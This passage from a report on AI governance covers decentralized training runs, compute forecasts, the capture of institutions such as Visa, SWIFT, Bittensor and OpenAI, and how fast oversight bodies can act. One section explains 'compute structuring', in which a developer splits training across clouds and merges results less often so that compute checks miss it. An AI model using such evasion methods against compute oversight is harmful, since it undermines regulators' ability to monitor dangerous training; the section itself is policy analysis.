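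The resulting 8.6-billion-parameter model scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. Dendrite Holdings does not identify the training data or report checking it for test questions, so the questions may have been more familiar to one model than the other. Contributors also had to train their challengers alone, which limits how much computing can go into a single improvement. TAO Daily had earlier quoted Teutonic's founder promising a trillion-parameter model.

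### The thousandfold gap

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But decentralized runs had been growing by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, while frontier training had recently grown by a factor of 5. The gap would therefore shrink by a factor of four each year and disappear after

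ln 1,000 ÷ ln (20 ÷ 5) = 5.0 years

Epoch AI's unrounded figures give five and a half years.

It does not expect this to happen, mainly because finding enough chips would be difficult. Slow connections are a smaller obstacle, since developers have yet to combine many of the techniques for coping with them. Early growth was fast because the first runs were tiny, and a network can't keep growing twentyfold once it needs a large share of the world's computers.

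Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate how far decentralized training could grow. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing power to study proteins, could have supported a 100-day training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to what GPT-4 required. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which would have been a frontier run in 2025.

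A network with Bitcoin's resources would be about 600 times too small for frontier training in 2030. A frontier run a thousand times the size of the largest decentralized run in Epoch AI's survey would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and five years of fivefold annual growth would raise that to about 2 × 10³⁰. Better chips would help the network, but they would also help the companies it competes with.

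Covenant-72B falls within the range that Epoch AI had already given for decentralized runs, and neither Pluralis-8B nor Orion-100B came close to it. So these runs do not show the twentyfold growth continuing in 2026.

In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, had drawn a more optimistic lesson from Bitcoin. He calculated that its miners used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, dozens of times what the 350,000 AI chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would use. He concluded that a network with the right incentives could become larger than any company's data centers. Epoch AI's comparison of spending is more informative, because AI chips cost far more than mining machines for the same amount of electricity. Bitcoin's $30 billion would pay for only about one gigawatt of AI computing.

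Large companies can also copy any method that works. Microsoft and OpenAI appear to train models across several data centers, according to Transformer, and Google DeepMind developed some of the main techniques for training over slow connections. Prime Intellect itself trained its larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

### The case for a network without an owner

Long wants an open, publicly owned competitor to the few companies that sell frontier models. People could build on its models without asking permission, and no company could withdraw the models. Long also mentions that electricity could be cheaper, because owners can put small groups of chips wherever there is surplus power.

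Users of hosted models risk losing access, as happened when Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights would be safe from this, but a company like Moonshot AI already provides that protection by publishing its weights. A decentralized network that trained its own models would have the further advantage of not needing such a company to keep publishing, since Moonshot could keep its next model private.

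A network with no central owner would need a way to pay for training. Participants in Covenant-72B earned tokens, but anyone can now use the model without paying them. Pluralis wants to keep the pieces of a model on different computers so that no participant ever has all of it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes a method for training and running a model this way. The network could then charge for access and share the revenue among those who trained the model.

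This would solve the funding problem by letting the network sell access to its weights, but people could no longer take the weights and fork the model. Users would again depend on whoever set the network's prices and rules.

Another advantage, according to Kryś and colleagues, is that hospitals or carmakers that would never give their data to an AI company might let a shared model train on it inside their own systems. A network would not need to match the frontier to be useful for this, because AI companies do not have the data.

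### Hardware and authority

One company can make all the decisions about a model that is trained on hundreds of people's computers. Kryś and colleagues therefore distinguish "distributed" training, in which a central organization coordinates computers in several places, from "decentralised" training, which has no central coordinator. They wrote in 2025 that no network was yet fully decentralized.

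The projects of 2026 left their organizers with most of the authority:

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B | Teutonic-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the model? | Covenant AI | Pluralis | The organizers |
| Who chose the training text? | Covenant AI | Pluralis | Each contributor |
| Who could join? | Anyone with enough chips | Anyone whom Pluralis's gatekeeper program admitted | Anyone with a compatible model |
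| What decided whose work counted? | A validator running Gauntlet | Pluralis's rules, with its own machines averaging the updates | The organizers' automatic test |

Covenant AI also changed the training schedule during the run. It postponed a planned slowdown in learning when fewer participants than expected joined, and later reduced the size of each merged update when progress stalled. These were ordinary engineering decisions, but the people who supplied the chips had no vote on them.

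Pluralis kept even more control. Contributors could hold only the middle layers of the model, while Pluralis ran the first and last layers on its own cloud computers. Its machines also saved copies of the model's parts, so Pluralis could presumably put them together. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". They want later versions to work without those nodes.

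There are good reasons to restrict entry at first. Macrocosmos opened an earlier network to everyone in June 2025, and overload and deliberate attacks brought it down almost immediately. Nous Research screened the owners of the computers in the trial version of its Psyche network and promised open entry later, according to its *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. Organizers who keep such promises will have to give up control just when their network becomes valuable.

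Teutonic gives contributors the most freedom, since they choose their own data and methods. But its organizers decide what the test measures, and the holder of the best model receives the entire reward, according to TAO Daily. Contributors therefore have a strong financial reason to improve what the test measures and none to work on anything else, which gives the organizers much of the influence an employer would have.

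Control of the payment system also matters (see the comparison of capture below). Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending Covenant AI's rewards, which Steeves said he had no power to do, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

### Overseeing scattered training

Many plans for regulating AI assume that frontier training happens in a few large data centers that inspectors can find. MacAskill's limit on training runs and the Visa-style network's checks on chip rentals would be harder to enforce if a developer could split a run into small pieces.

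A developer could rent modest numbers of chips from several cloud companies and merge the results over the internet. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. A company that rented eight chips to a participant in Covenant-72B's training would have seen at most about 6% of it. The company would have noticed uploads of about 2 gigabytes roughly every 20 minutes, which many ordinary businesses also send. A developer could make this pattern harder to recognize by merging results less often.

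Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, quoted in Transformer, reply that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several sites, so a government can watch their chip purchases. They add that cloud companies know who rents large numbers of chips and could share that information to catch a customer who splits an order. Kryś and colleagues agree that sharing this information might work, but they warn that governments and companies are not preparing these checks fast enough.

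This reply works best for large companies that spread training over their own sites. It is less convincing for a network of strangers, some of whom own their chips. The better reply for such networks is that they are still too small to train the most dangerous models, but how soon they reach a limit depends on where it is set. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10²⁴ operations that Hausenloy and colleagues would allow outside their worldwide project, so a run about twice as large would reach that limit. MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ is about 2,100 times Covenant-72B's total, and decentralized runs would not reach it until late 2028 even if they grew twentyfold each year.

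Open networks are also easy to notice because they advertise for participants, and an inspector could join one like anybody else. Stopping them is harder. A fully decentralized network would continue when any one participant left, and it might have no one in charge to receive an order. A secret run split among cloud companies, by contrast, is difficult to find but has an operator whom a court can punish.

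Existing networks still depend on particular companies. A court could order Covenant AI or Pluralis to stop, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their updates through Cloudflare's storage service. If a future network kept copies of every part of its model on many computers in different countries, a government could stop the model from working only by disconnecting every copy of at least one part.

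Once a network publishes a model's weights, shutting the network down no longer stops people from using the model. Covenant AI released Covenant-72B under a license that lets anyone use and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. The same is true of models that companies publish. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large public model for many users still takes specialized chips, which are usually in data centers, so governments can at least interfere with large-scale misuse. Networks that also run models on scattered computers would weaken this control.

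A company that plans to publish a model's weights can at least test them first and decide not to release them. A network that pays for better predictions gives no one a reason to test or withhold them. Dendrite Holdings documents no safety training for Teutonic-I and leaves moderation and human oversight to whoever uses the model.

Limits on computing power may also miss the later stages of training, which suit scattered computers better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Different computers can produce these attempts separately and keep working for a while with a slightly outdated model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from a public model with 32 billion parameters. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a model for everyday use whose later training took place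 entirely on Psyche. A group that started with the best public weights could therefore add new abilities without a training run large enough to need approval.

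## Which designs resist capture

A body that builds or oversees AI can come to serve its largest member, its industry, a state, or the insiders who run it day to day. Insiders include large token holders in token-governed networks, since they are often the founders. A design that prevents capture by one of these parties may not prevent capture by another. For example, Visa's rules kept any single bank from taking over, but the banks together still used Visa to shut out competitors.

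In each of these cases somebody tried to turn an institution to their own ends, or critics said so:

| Case | Who sought control | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's ban on rival cards | Its member banks | Captured, then recovered | An antitrust ruling |
| Price quotes on Nasdaq | Securities dealers | Captured, then recovered | Public price data and a federal supervisor |
| Copy protection in web standards | Browser and media companies | Disputed | The companies' ability to go ahead anyway |
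| Iranian banks on SWIFT, 2018 | The United States | Gave way | The threat of sanctions |
| Sale of the .org registry | Its owner and a private buyer | Resisted | ICANN's right to refuse, and a state attorney general |
| Aragon's treasury | A group of token holders | Closed down | Custody of the money |
| Bittensor | Its founders' circle | Insiders still in control in mid-2026 | Three cryptographic keys |
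| OpenAI's nonprofit | Managers, staff and investors | Partly recovered | A threat to quit, then two attorneys general |

### The largest member

Visa required every director to come from a different bank, and Bank of America gradually gave up its extra seats. The limits appear to have worked. According to the appeals court ruling *Second Circuit Decision in U.S. v. Visa (02-6074)* (Leval, 2003), about 14,000 banks owned Visa's American network by 2003, and none dominated card issuing.

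Google accepted a similar limit on A2A, a protocol that lets AI agents from different companies exchange tasks. It gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. *Sustainability by Design in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the committee that now controls the protocol. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Salesforce, SAP, IBM and ServiceNow have one seat each. A disputed change needs 51% of the votes, or five of the eight, so Google can't force a change alone. But independent contributors could not join the committee for its first 18 months, so the arrangement mainly protects the eight companies from one another.

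Anyone may propose changes to ERC-8004, a standard for identifying AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Wang and Zhang compared it with A2A, using a language model to label 4,323 public comments and code contributions from the two projects by institution, topic and position. In both projects, a small core did most of the work. About a third of participants in ERC-8004 and nearly half in A2A stayed on the margins of the discussion, so open participation did not give everyone much influence.

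A company can also dominate a project by employing the people who do the work. In a 2022 paper, Zhang, Stol, Liu and Zhou studied OpenStack, open-source data-center software that many companies develop together. They applied a measure of market dominance from economics to companies' contributions and found a dominant company in more than 73% of OpenStack's repositories, the separately managed parts of its code. Repositories with a dominant company were less likely to survive. Dominance may sometimes be a symptom of decline, because one pattern they found was a single company staying after the others had left.

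Voting limits can't prevent this kind of influence, and forking helps less if everyone who understands the code has the same employer. An AI safety body that borrowed most of its testers from one laboratory would have the same weakness, even if that laboratory had only one vote in twelve.

### The industry as a whole

Visa and Mastercard each let their member banks issue the other's cards, but both prohibited them from issuing American Express or Discover cards. A bank that wanted to issue American Express cards would have had to leave both of the largest networks, and no US bank was willing to. American Express did find partners abroad and in Puerto Rico, which suggests that the bans kept US banks away.

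The Justice Department sued. After a 34-day trial, a judge ruled in 2001 that the bans violated the Sherman Act and ordered the networks to revoke them. The appeals court agreed in 2003. Visa's internal limits on large banks did not help American Express, because the members were not in conflict, and merchants and rival networks, who might have objected, had no vote.

Mastercard and Visa then stopped being associations of banks. Visa listed its shares in March 2008 and raised $17.9 billion. The two companies changed partly because, while competing banks owned a network, a court could treat the fees it set as an agreement among competitors.

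Complaints about Visa continued under its new owners. In 2024 the Justice Department accused it of monopolizing the American market for debit card networks. The department says Visa handles 60% of debit transactions, collects more than $7 billion a year in fees on them, and uses its contracts to keep banks and merchants from sending payments through cheaper rivals. It also accuses Visa of making agreements with potential competitors to keep them out of the market. Koeltl (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, refused to dismiss the case, but a judge must assume at that stage that the government's allegations are true, so the ruling does not settle whether they are.

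Payments Dive reports that Visa denies running an illegal monopoly and says it had legitimate business reasons for its conduct, and that a trial seems likely in 2028. If the government wins, Visa will have excluded rivals both as a cooperative and as an investor-owned company. Its size would then matter more than who owned it, and turning AI laboratories into cooperatives would not by itself make them treat competitors fairly.

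Congress has also tried to protect merchants with a 2010 law that requires every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, so that a merchant can choose the cheaper one. Visa's large market share shows that the right to choose may not be enough to protect them, but that right does not depend on Visa's members voting against their own interests.

Industry bodies meant to police their members can fail in the same way. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 1991 price quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the stocks the dealers almost never used the odd eighths. As a result, the gap between their buying and selling prices, which the dealers kept, stayed at 25 cents or more.

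The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the predecessor of FINRA, was responsible for policing these dealers. In 1996, the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to do so and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The NASD agreed to fill at least half of its board with people from outside the industry and to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years.

The NASD recovered because outsiders could see the prices and the SEC could force it to change. Nobody outside an AI laboratory has comparable records of its safety tests, so an AI oversight body would have to publish the results or let independent researchers inspect them. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also start without a public supervisor like the SEC.

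Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, an article for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele thinks a self-regulatory organization could be one part of AI regulation but should never be all of it, and warns against a system that mainly benefits a few established companies.

Public supervisors have biases too. Critics accuse FINRA of going easy on large firms, but Gadinis found a similar pattern at the SEC in a 2012 study of its cases against brokers from 1998 and from 2005 to early 2007. Cases against large firms were more likely to name the company but no individuals, and employees of large firms were less likely to be banned from the industry. A public supervisor makes capture harder, but it also needs oversight, such as published statistics on whom it punishes.

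### The W3C vote on copy protection

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the standards for web pages. Its members are mostly companies and universities, and each has one vote regardless of its size. In 2017 they voted on Encrypted Media Extensions, a standard way for browsers to play copy-protected video. Engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix had edited the text.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that American law can make it illegal to bypass copy protection even for a legitimate purpose, such as looking for security flaws. It wanted members to promise not to sue researchers under such laws. The W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the standard without the promise, and the foundation forced the first appeal vote in the W3C's history. Members upheld the decision by 108 votes to 57, with 20 abstentions, and the foundation resigned.

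Critics saw this as capture, because the W3C promotes an open web and the standard relies on secret software. Berners-Lee argued that video companies would use copy protection anyway, and that a common standard would be safer for users than the earlier separate plug-ins. He had a point, since the main browsers already supported the system. The companies also won a majority under a rule that gave them no extra votes.

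At the W3C, the right to leave helped the strongest members. Browser makers could ignore the W3C and still reach nearly every user, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation gave up its only vote by leaving. A voluntary AI body would face the same problem. If the leading laboratories could release their models without its approval, they could get their way by threatening to do so, whatever the voting rules. That threat would be weaker if buyers or the law made the body hard to avoid.

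### States: SWIFT and sanctions

SWIFT's limit of two board seats per country has not kept governments from using it to enforce sanctions. In March 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, shortly after a US Senate committee approved possible penalties against SWIFT. SWIFT is based in Belgium, so it had to obey. It reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program.

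The United States withdrew from that agreement and restored its sanctions in November 2018. The European Union still supported the agreement and had forbidden European companies to comply with the American sanctions. SWIFT nevertheless suspended several Iranian banks, saying this protected the stability of the global financial system. The US Treasury had warned that SWIFT could face sanctions if it kept serving them.

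The 2018 decision is the best example of capture by a state, because SWIFT followed a foreign government against its own government's policy. In 2012, and again in 2022 when the European Union had it disconnect seven Russian banks, SWIFT followed the law of the place where it is based. The United States did not need more board seats to influence the 2018 decision, because SWIFT's member banks could not do without access to dollars. SWIFT has resisted weaker pressure, as in 2014, when it publicly refused political demands to disconnect banks and no government ordered it to do so.

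The location of SWIFT's computers gave the United States another kind of power. After September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain records of international payments from SWIFT's American data center. When newspapers revealed this in 2006, European regulators objected, and SWIFT built a center in Switzerland so that messages within Europe could stay out of the United States. The Treasury lost direct access to those messages, but a 2010 treaty with the European Union let it request them, with Europol, the EU's police agency, checking each request.

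The location and supply of a joint AI project's chips therefore matter as much as its voting rules. Voting rules can reduce a dominant state's formal power, as happened when Intelsat's members renegotiated the American share, but they can't protect a project whose computers stop working when one government withholds parts. The export controls on Anthropic's models showed that private companies are no safer.

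### Insiders and the sale of .org

More than 10 million websites, many of them run by charities, have addresses ending in .org. A nonprofit called the Public Interest Registry manages these names under a contract with ICANN. In November 2019 the nonprofit's parent, the Internet Society, announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion.

ICANN had removed the limit on .org prices a few months earlier, although most of the thousands of people who commented objected. A former chief executive of ICANN was advising Ethos. Charities feared that a buyer who had to repay investors would raise fees, and that they could not easily leave .org because changing their web addresses would break every link to their sites. The charities had no vote in the Internet Society's decision.

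The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, and ICANN repeatedly delayed its answer. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits in the state, urged ICANN to refuse and suggested that his office might act if it did not. Two weeks later ICANN's board blocked the sale, citing the $360 million of debt the registry would have to take on and the loss of the registry's nonprofit status.

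ICANN had the right to refuse the sale, but it might not have used it without outside pressure. Its record on the price limit is less reassuring. The domain seller Namecheap challenged that decision in an independent review and won on its claim that ICANN had not been transparent, yet the contracts stayed the same, as Bekele points out in CircleID. The review panel had no power to change them, whereas California's attorney general could threaten ICANN with consequences. An AI body registered as a nonprofit would also be supervised by a state attorney general, but that supervision would depend on one official's priorities.

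### Token votes and the Aragon treasury

Token-governed organizations let holders vote on spending or software changes, usually with one vote per token. Anyone can buy tokens, but few people hold enough to affect a vote. Feichtinger and colleagues, whose results Wang and Zhang cite, studied 21 such organizations and found that in 17 of them, fewer than ten participants had effective control. Turnout in the typical organization was only about 4%. Low turnout makes it easier for a small group to win, because the group needs far fewer than half of all tokens.

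Votes also give less control if someone else holds the money. In 2023, holders of the ANT token nominally decided what Aragon, a project that makes software for token-governed organizations, did. But a Swiss nonprofit, the Aragon Association, legally controlled a treasury worth about $155 million. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Lessons from Frontier-Industry Governance* describes how a group of holders organized quick votes to pay the treasury out to holders. The Association called this a hostile attempt to extract money and moved the funds to an account with stricter controls.

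The Association could keep the money but could not restore the community's trust. Important contributors left, and by the end of the year the Association had decided to close down and let holders exchange their tokens for a share of the treasury at a fixed rate. Whether the holders or the Association captured Aragon depends on whose purpose counts. Holders who had bought tokens for less than the value of the treasury behind them had a good reason to want a payout, while developers who depended on treasury grants did not.

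A decentralized network that sold access to an AI model would build up a similar treasury. Its founders should decide early what token holders may spend it on, and probably require long notice before any payout so other holders have time to vote.

### Who controls Bittensor

Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, is divided into "subnets", each with its own task and rewards. Validators score the work, and the more tokens people have deposited with the network ("staked") in support of a validator, the more its scores count.

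Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how concentrated these deposits were, using daily records for 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of the wallets together held a majority of the stake.

They also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration. If wallet *i* holds a fraction *sᵢ* of the stake, the index is

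*H* = Σ *sᵢ*²

and 1/*H* is the number of equal-sized holders that would give the same concentration. The median subnet had an index of 0.089, equivalent to about eleven equal holders. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

Rewards were also more strongly correlated with stake than with quality. Among the people who did the AI work, the correlation with stake was 0.5 to 0.8 in most subnets, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for scores of how much validators trusted their output.

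These numbers have limits. One person can own many wallets, and a validator's wallet can hold deposits from many people. Most wallets belonged to workers who may have had little reason to stake much, which makes the richest 1% look more dominant. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which has its own decentralized AI platform. Bittensor also changed how it divides rewards among subnets the day after the period their data covers.

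Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. In their tests, this increased the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a rich holder could avoid the cap by spreading tokens over many wallets. Visa could limit a large bank's power because it knew who its members were. A permissionless network doesn't identify its members, so it can't easily use the rule that worked best for Visa.

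### From Templar to Teutonic

The subnet that produced Covenant-72B was called Templar. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare called the network's promise that no single entity controls it "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). He accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off the subnet's rewards, interfering with its chat channels and selling tokens to put pressure on the company. Bittensor's token lost 15% of its value within two hours.

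Dare profited from leaving. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that he sold subnet tokens worth about $10 million within hours of the announcement. TAO Daily favors Bittensor, but it cites public transaction records and concedes that some of Dare's harshest critics accept part of his complaint about the network's governance.

Steeves replied that he could not suspend rewards and had only sold some of his tokens, which any holder may do. The Block reports that he admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts in a channel. Both accounts of the rewards could be true. Gaspar writes in *State of Bittensor* that the network then based a subnet's rewards on how many tokens people were moving into or out of it. A large holder could therefore reduce a subnet's income just by selling. Gaspar, who works for a trading firm and discloses a financial interest in Bittensor, thinks Steeves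 dispelled many of the allegations.

Four days after the announcement, Steeves restarted the subnet as Teutonic and replaced Covenant AI's method with a new contest. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes him as saying he had written the original method too. In TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, the co-founder of Macrocosmos, which runs other subnets, says Steeves paid to start Templar and hired its first staff. Dendrite Holdings lists Steeves as the first author of the model Teutonic released in August.

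The renamed subnet also had a new operator, who was one of the network's founders. Covenant AI left with its staff and methods, and its model was already public, but it could not take the subnet's rewards or chip suppliers with it. The suppliers had no vote on the departure or on who took over.

Dare kept one form of control, the cryptographic key that identifies a subnet's owner. The owner receives 18% of the subnet's rewards, and at first nobody could take the key away. Dare continued to collect that share after leaving, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*. Steeves had to tell people not to buy the subnet's tokens until this changed.

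Bittensor changed the rule in July 2026. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, explains that people can now lock up a subnet's tokens to earn "conviction", which grows with time. If someone permanently locks *m* tokens, their conviction after *t* days is about

*m* × (1 − *e*^(−*t*/43))

Once a subnet is a year old and its total conviction exceeds 10% of its tokens, whoever has the most conviction becomes the owner. A person who locked 15% of the tokens would reach the 10% threshold alone in about 47 days (43 × ln 3).

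The winner may need much less. If three people had conviction worth 4%, 3.5% and 3% of the tokens, for a total of 10.5%, the one with 4% would take the subnet and its income. The current owner has an advantage because conviction from tokens locked in the owner's name counts in full immediately. The takeover rule makes it harder for an owner to leave and keep collecting rewards, but easier for a rich outsider to take over a subnet that others have built.

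Control of the whole network is even more concentrated. Its software can change only with the approval of the "Triumvirate", a group of three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor. Bittensor's *Governance* states that there is "no on-chain voting today". An earlier senate of large holders no longer exists. The network's users therefore can't block a change, which confirms part of Dare's charge but does not prove that Steeves controls the other keyholders.

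A replacement was still waiting to launch in the summer of 2026, and Gaspar reports a goal of fully decentralized governance by the end of the year. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes how it would work:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. Two of the three members of the Triumvirate have to approve it within seven days.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have one or two days to object. Sixteen are leading subnet owners and sixteen are the largest eligible stakeholders.
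4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it.

If 32 different people filled the seats, a veto would take 17 votes. The 16 subnet owners together would have exactly half the votes, so they could not stop a change unless at least one large stakeholder joined them. Reviewers who did not vote in time would in effect support the proposal. The plan would add a check on the Triumvirate, but the people who provide computers or use the models would still have no seats of their own.

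### OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust

Companies can also drift from their stated purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. To raise money, it created a for-profit company in 2019, capped investors' returns, and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. CLS Blue Sky Blog, whose writers sell governance services, describes a gap between the authority the board had on paper and the authority it could use. The threat of mass departure worked for the staff, as it had for the banks that founded Visa, and a safety board that can't withstand such a threat does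 not have the final say.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a larger change, in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business and receive shares in it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, were responsible for protecting the nonprofit's mission. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

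OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, while Microsoft held about 27% and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, which does not depend on its minority stake. The attorneys general also secured a safety committee at the foundation with authority to stop a release. But OpenAI dropped its limit on investors' profits, and nearly all of the foundation's directors, who are supposed to check the company, also sat on the board that runs it.

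Outside supervision preserved the nonprofit's formal control, as it had saved .org. But supervision could do less about OpenAI's need for money, which had led it to seek the change. A cooperative or joint project that had to raise tens of billions of dollars would face similar pressure, and it might not have an attorney general overseeing its mission.

Anthropic has a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, directors appointed by the trust made up a majority of the board in 2026. Shareholders can change the trust's powers only by a large majority, and the required majority rises over time. This gives Anthropic's trustees a better position than OpenAI's board had in 2023 if they disagree with investors, though employees still have the power to leave.

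## Which designs act fast enough

A body can resist capture and still act too late. Its speed depends on how long its founders take to set it up, how long it takes to make a rule, and how long it takes to deliver a product such as a satellite or a trained model. A design can be quick at one of these and slow at another. Visa's founders took 20 months to agree on a new corporation, but its staff later built a prototype communications system in 90 days. An overseer has no product to deliver, but a joint AI project would have to be quick at all three.

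### How fast AI companies release models

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, followed by GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 in July. It then released GPT-6 Astra in September (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*). OpenAI therefore released five flagship models in the 341 days after GPT-5.2, or one every 68 days on average. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on April 7 and released new versions on June 9, September 1 and November 9, or one every 72 days on average. A 70-day release interval is therefore a reasonable yardstick for 2026.

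It is also strict, because some of these releases were small steps. Keverenge reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra complained of unproductive loops and confusing answers. Counting only whole version numbers gives a much longer interval. OpenAI took about 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6, and Google took nearly eight months to go from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* dates Gemini 3.1 Pro to February 19, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that developers could use Gemini 4 Argon from October 14.

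Release dates are also a poor measure of how much better each model is. METR sent staff to Anthropic to measure this from internal data, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

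Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The same index shows a smaller acceleration, 1.4 times, when METR includes models from all developers. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures by April.

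If METR's central estimate is right, an institution that takes a year to decide now misses as much progress as it would have missed in two years at the earlier pace, possibly including the progress that matters most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is clearer once unreleased models are included, so an overseer that waits for a release before starting work will already be behind.

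METR's own work shows how hard it is to keep up with new releases, even with excellent access. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, slightly longer than one release interval. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15. By then Anthropic had released a new version of Mythos, and it released another one four days later.

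### Simcoe's study of the IETF

The best measurement of how commercial conflict affects rule-making comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) links a slowdown in the IETF's standard-setting between 1993 and 2003 to the rapid commercialization of the internet. As businesses joined, participants had more to gain or lose from the choice of a standard.

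In the economist's model, everyone on a committee benefits from a better standard, but whoever sponsors the winning technology benefits more, for example because rivals have to redesign their products. Some delay is useful because the technology improves while the committee argues, but delay becomes wasteful when participants have a lot to gain from winning and no cheap way to compensate the losers.

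According to Simcoe's 2010 manuscript of the article, participants submitted 3,521 drafts to IETF working groups over the eleven years, and the analysis covers the 2,601 that their authors revised at least once. For each group, Simcoe calculated the commercial share of email domains on its mailing list and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The ratio rose by about 30 percentage points across the IETF.

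Comparing commercial and academic groups directly could mislead, because commercial groups might work on harder problems. Simcoe therefore used the IETF's informational and experimental documents as a control. Working groups publish these through the same process as standards, but they carry no endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. A complex subject or a slow chair should delay both kinds of document, while a commercial fight should delay only the standards.

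In simplified form, the estimate comes from this equation:

*T* = *αS* + *βC* + *τ*(*S* × *C*) + controls

*T* is the number of days from a draft's first version to its last. *S* is 1 for a standard and 0 for a document without endorsement, and *C* is the group's commercial share in percentage points. *β* therefore captures ordinary delays associated with commercial participation, and *τ* the extra delay for standards.

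Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595. In the main model, each additional point adds 7.8 days (*τ*), so a rise of 30 points adds 234 days, or nearly eight months. Other versions of the model give 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or about four months to a year for the same rise.

The eight months are relative to the control documents, which came out slightly faster in more commercial groups (*β* is −3.3). In absolute terms, standards in those groups took only 4.5 days longer per point, or about four and a half months for 30 points. The larger figure is right only if standards would also have sped up had nobody fought over them. The control is also imperfect because an author may turn a controversial standard into an experimental document to get it published. Simcoe tried to correct for this by using the number of formal requirement words, such as "must", in the first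 draft, and found a larger effect.

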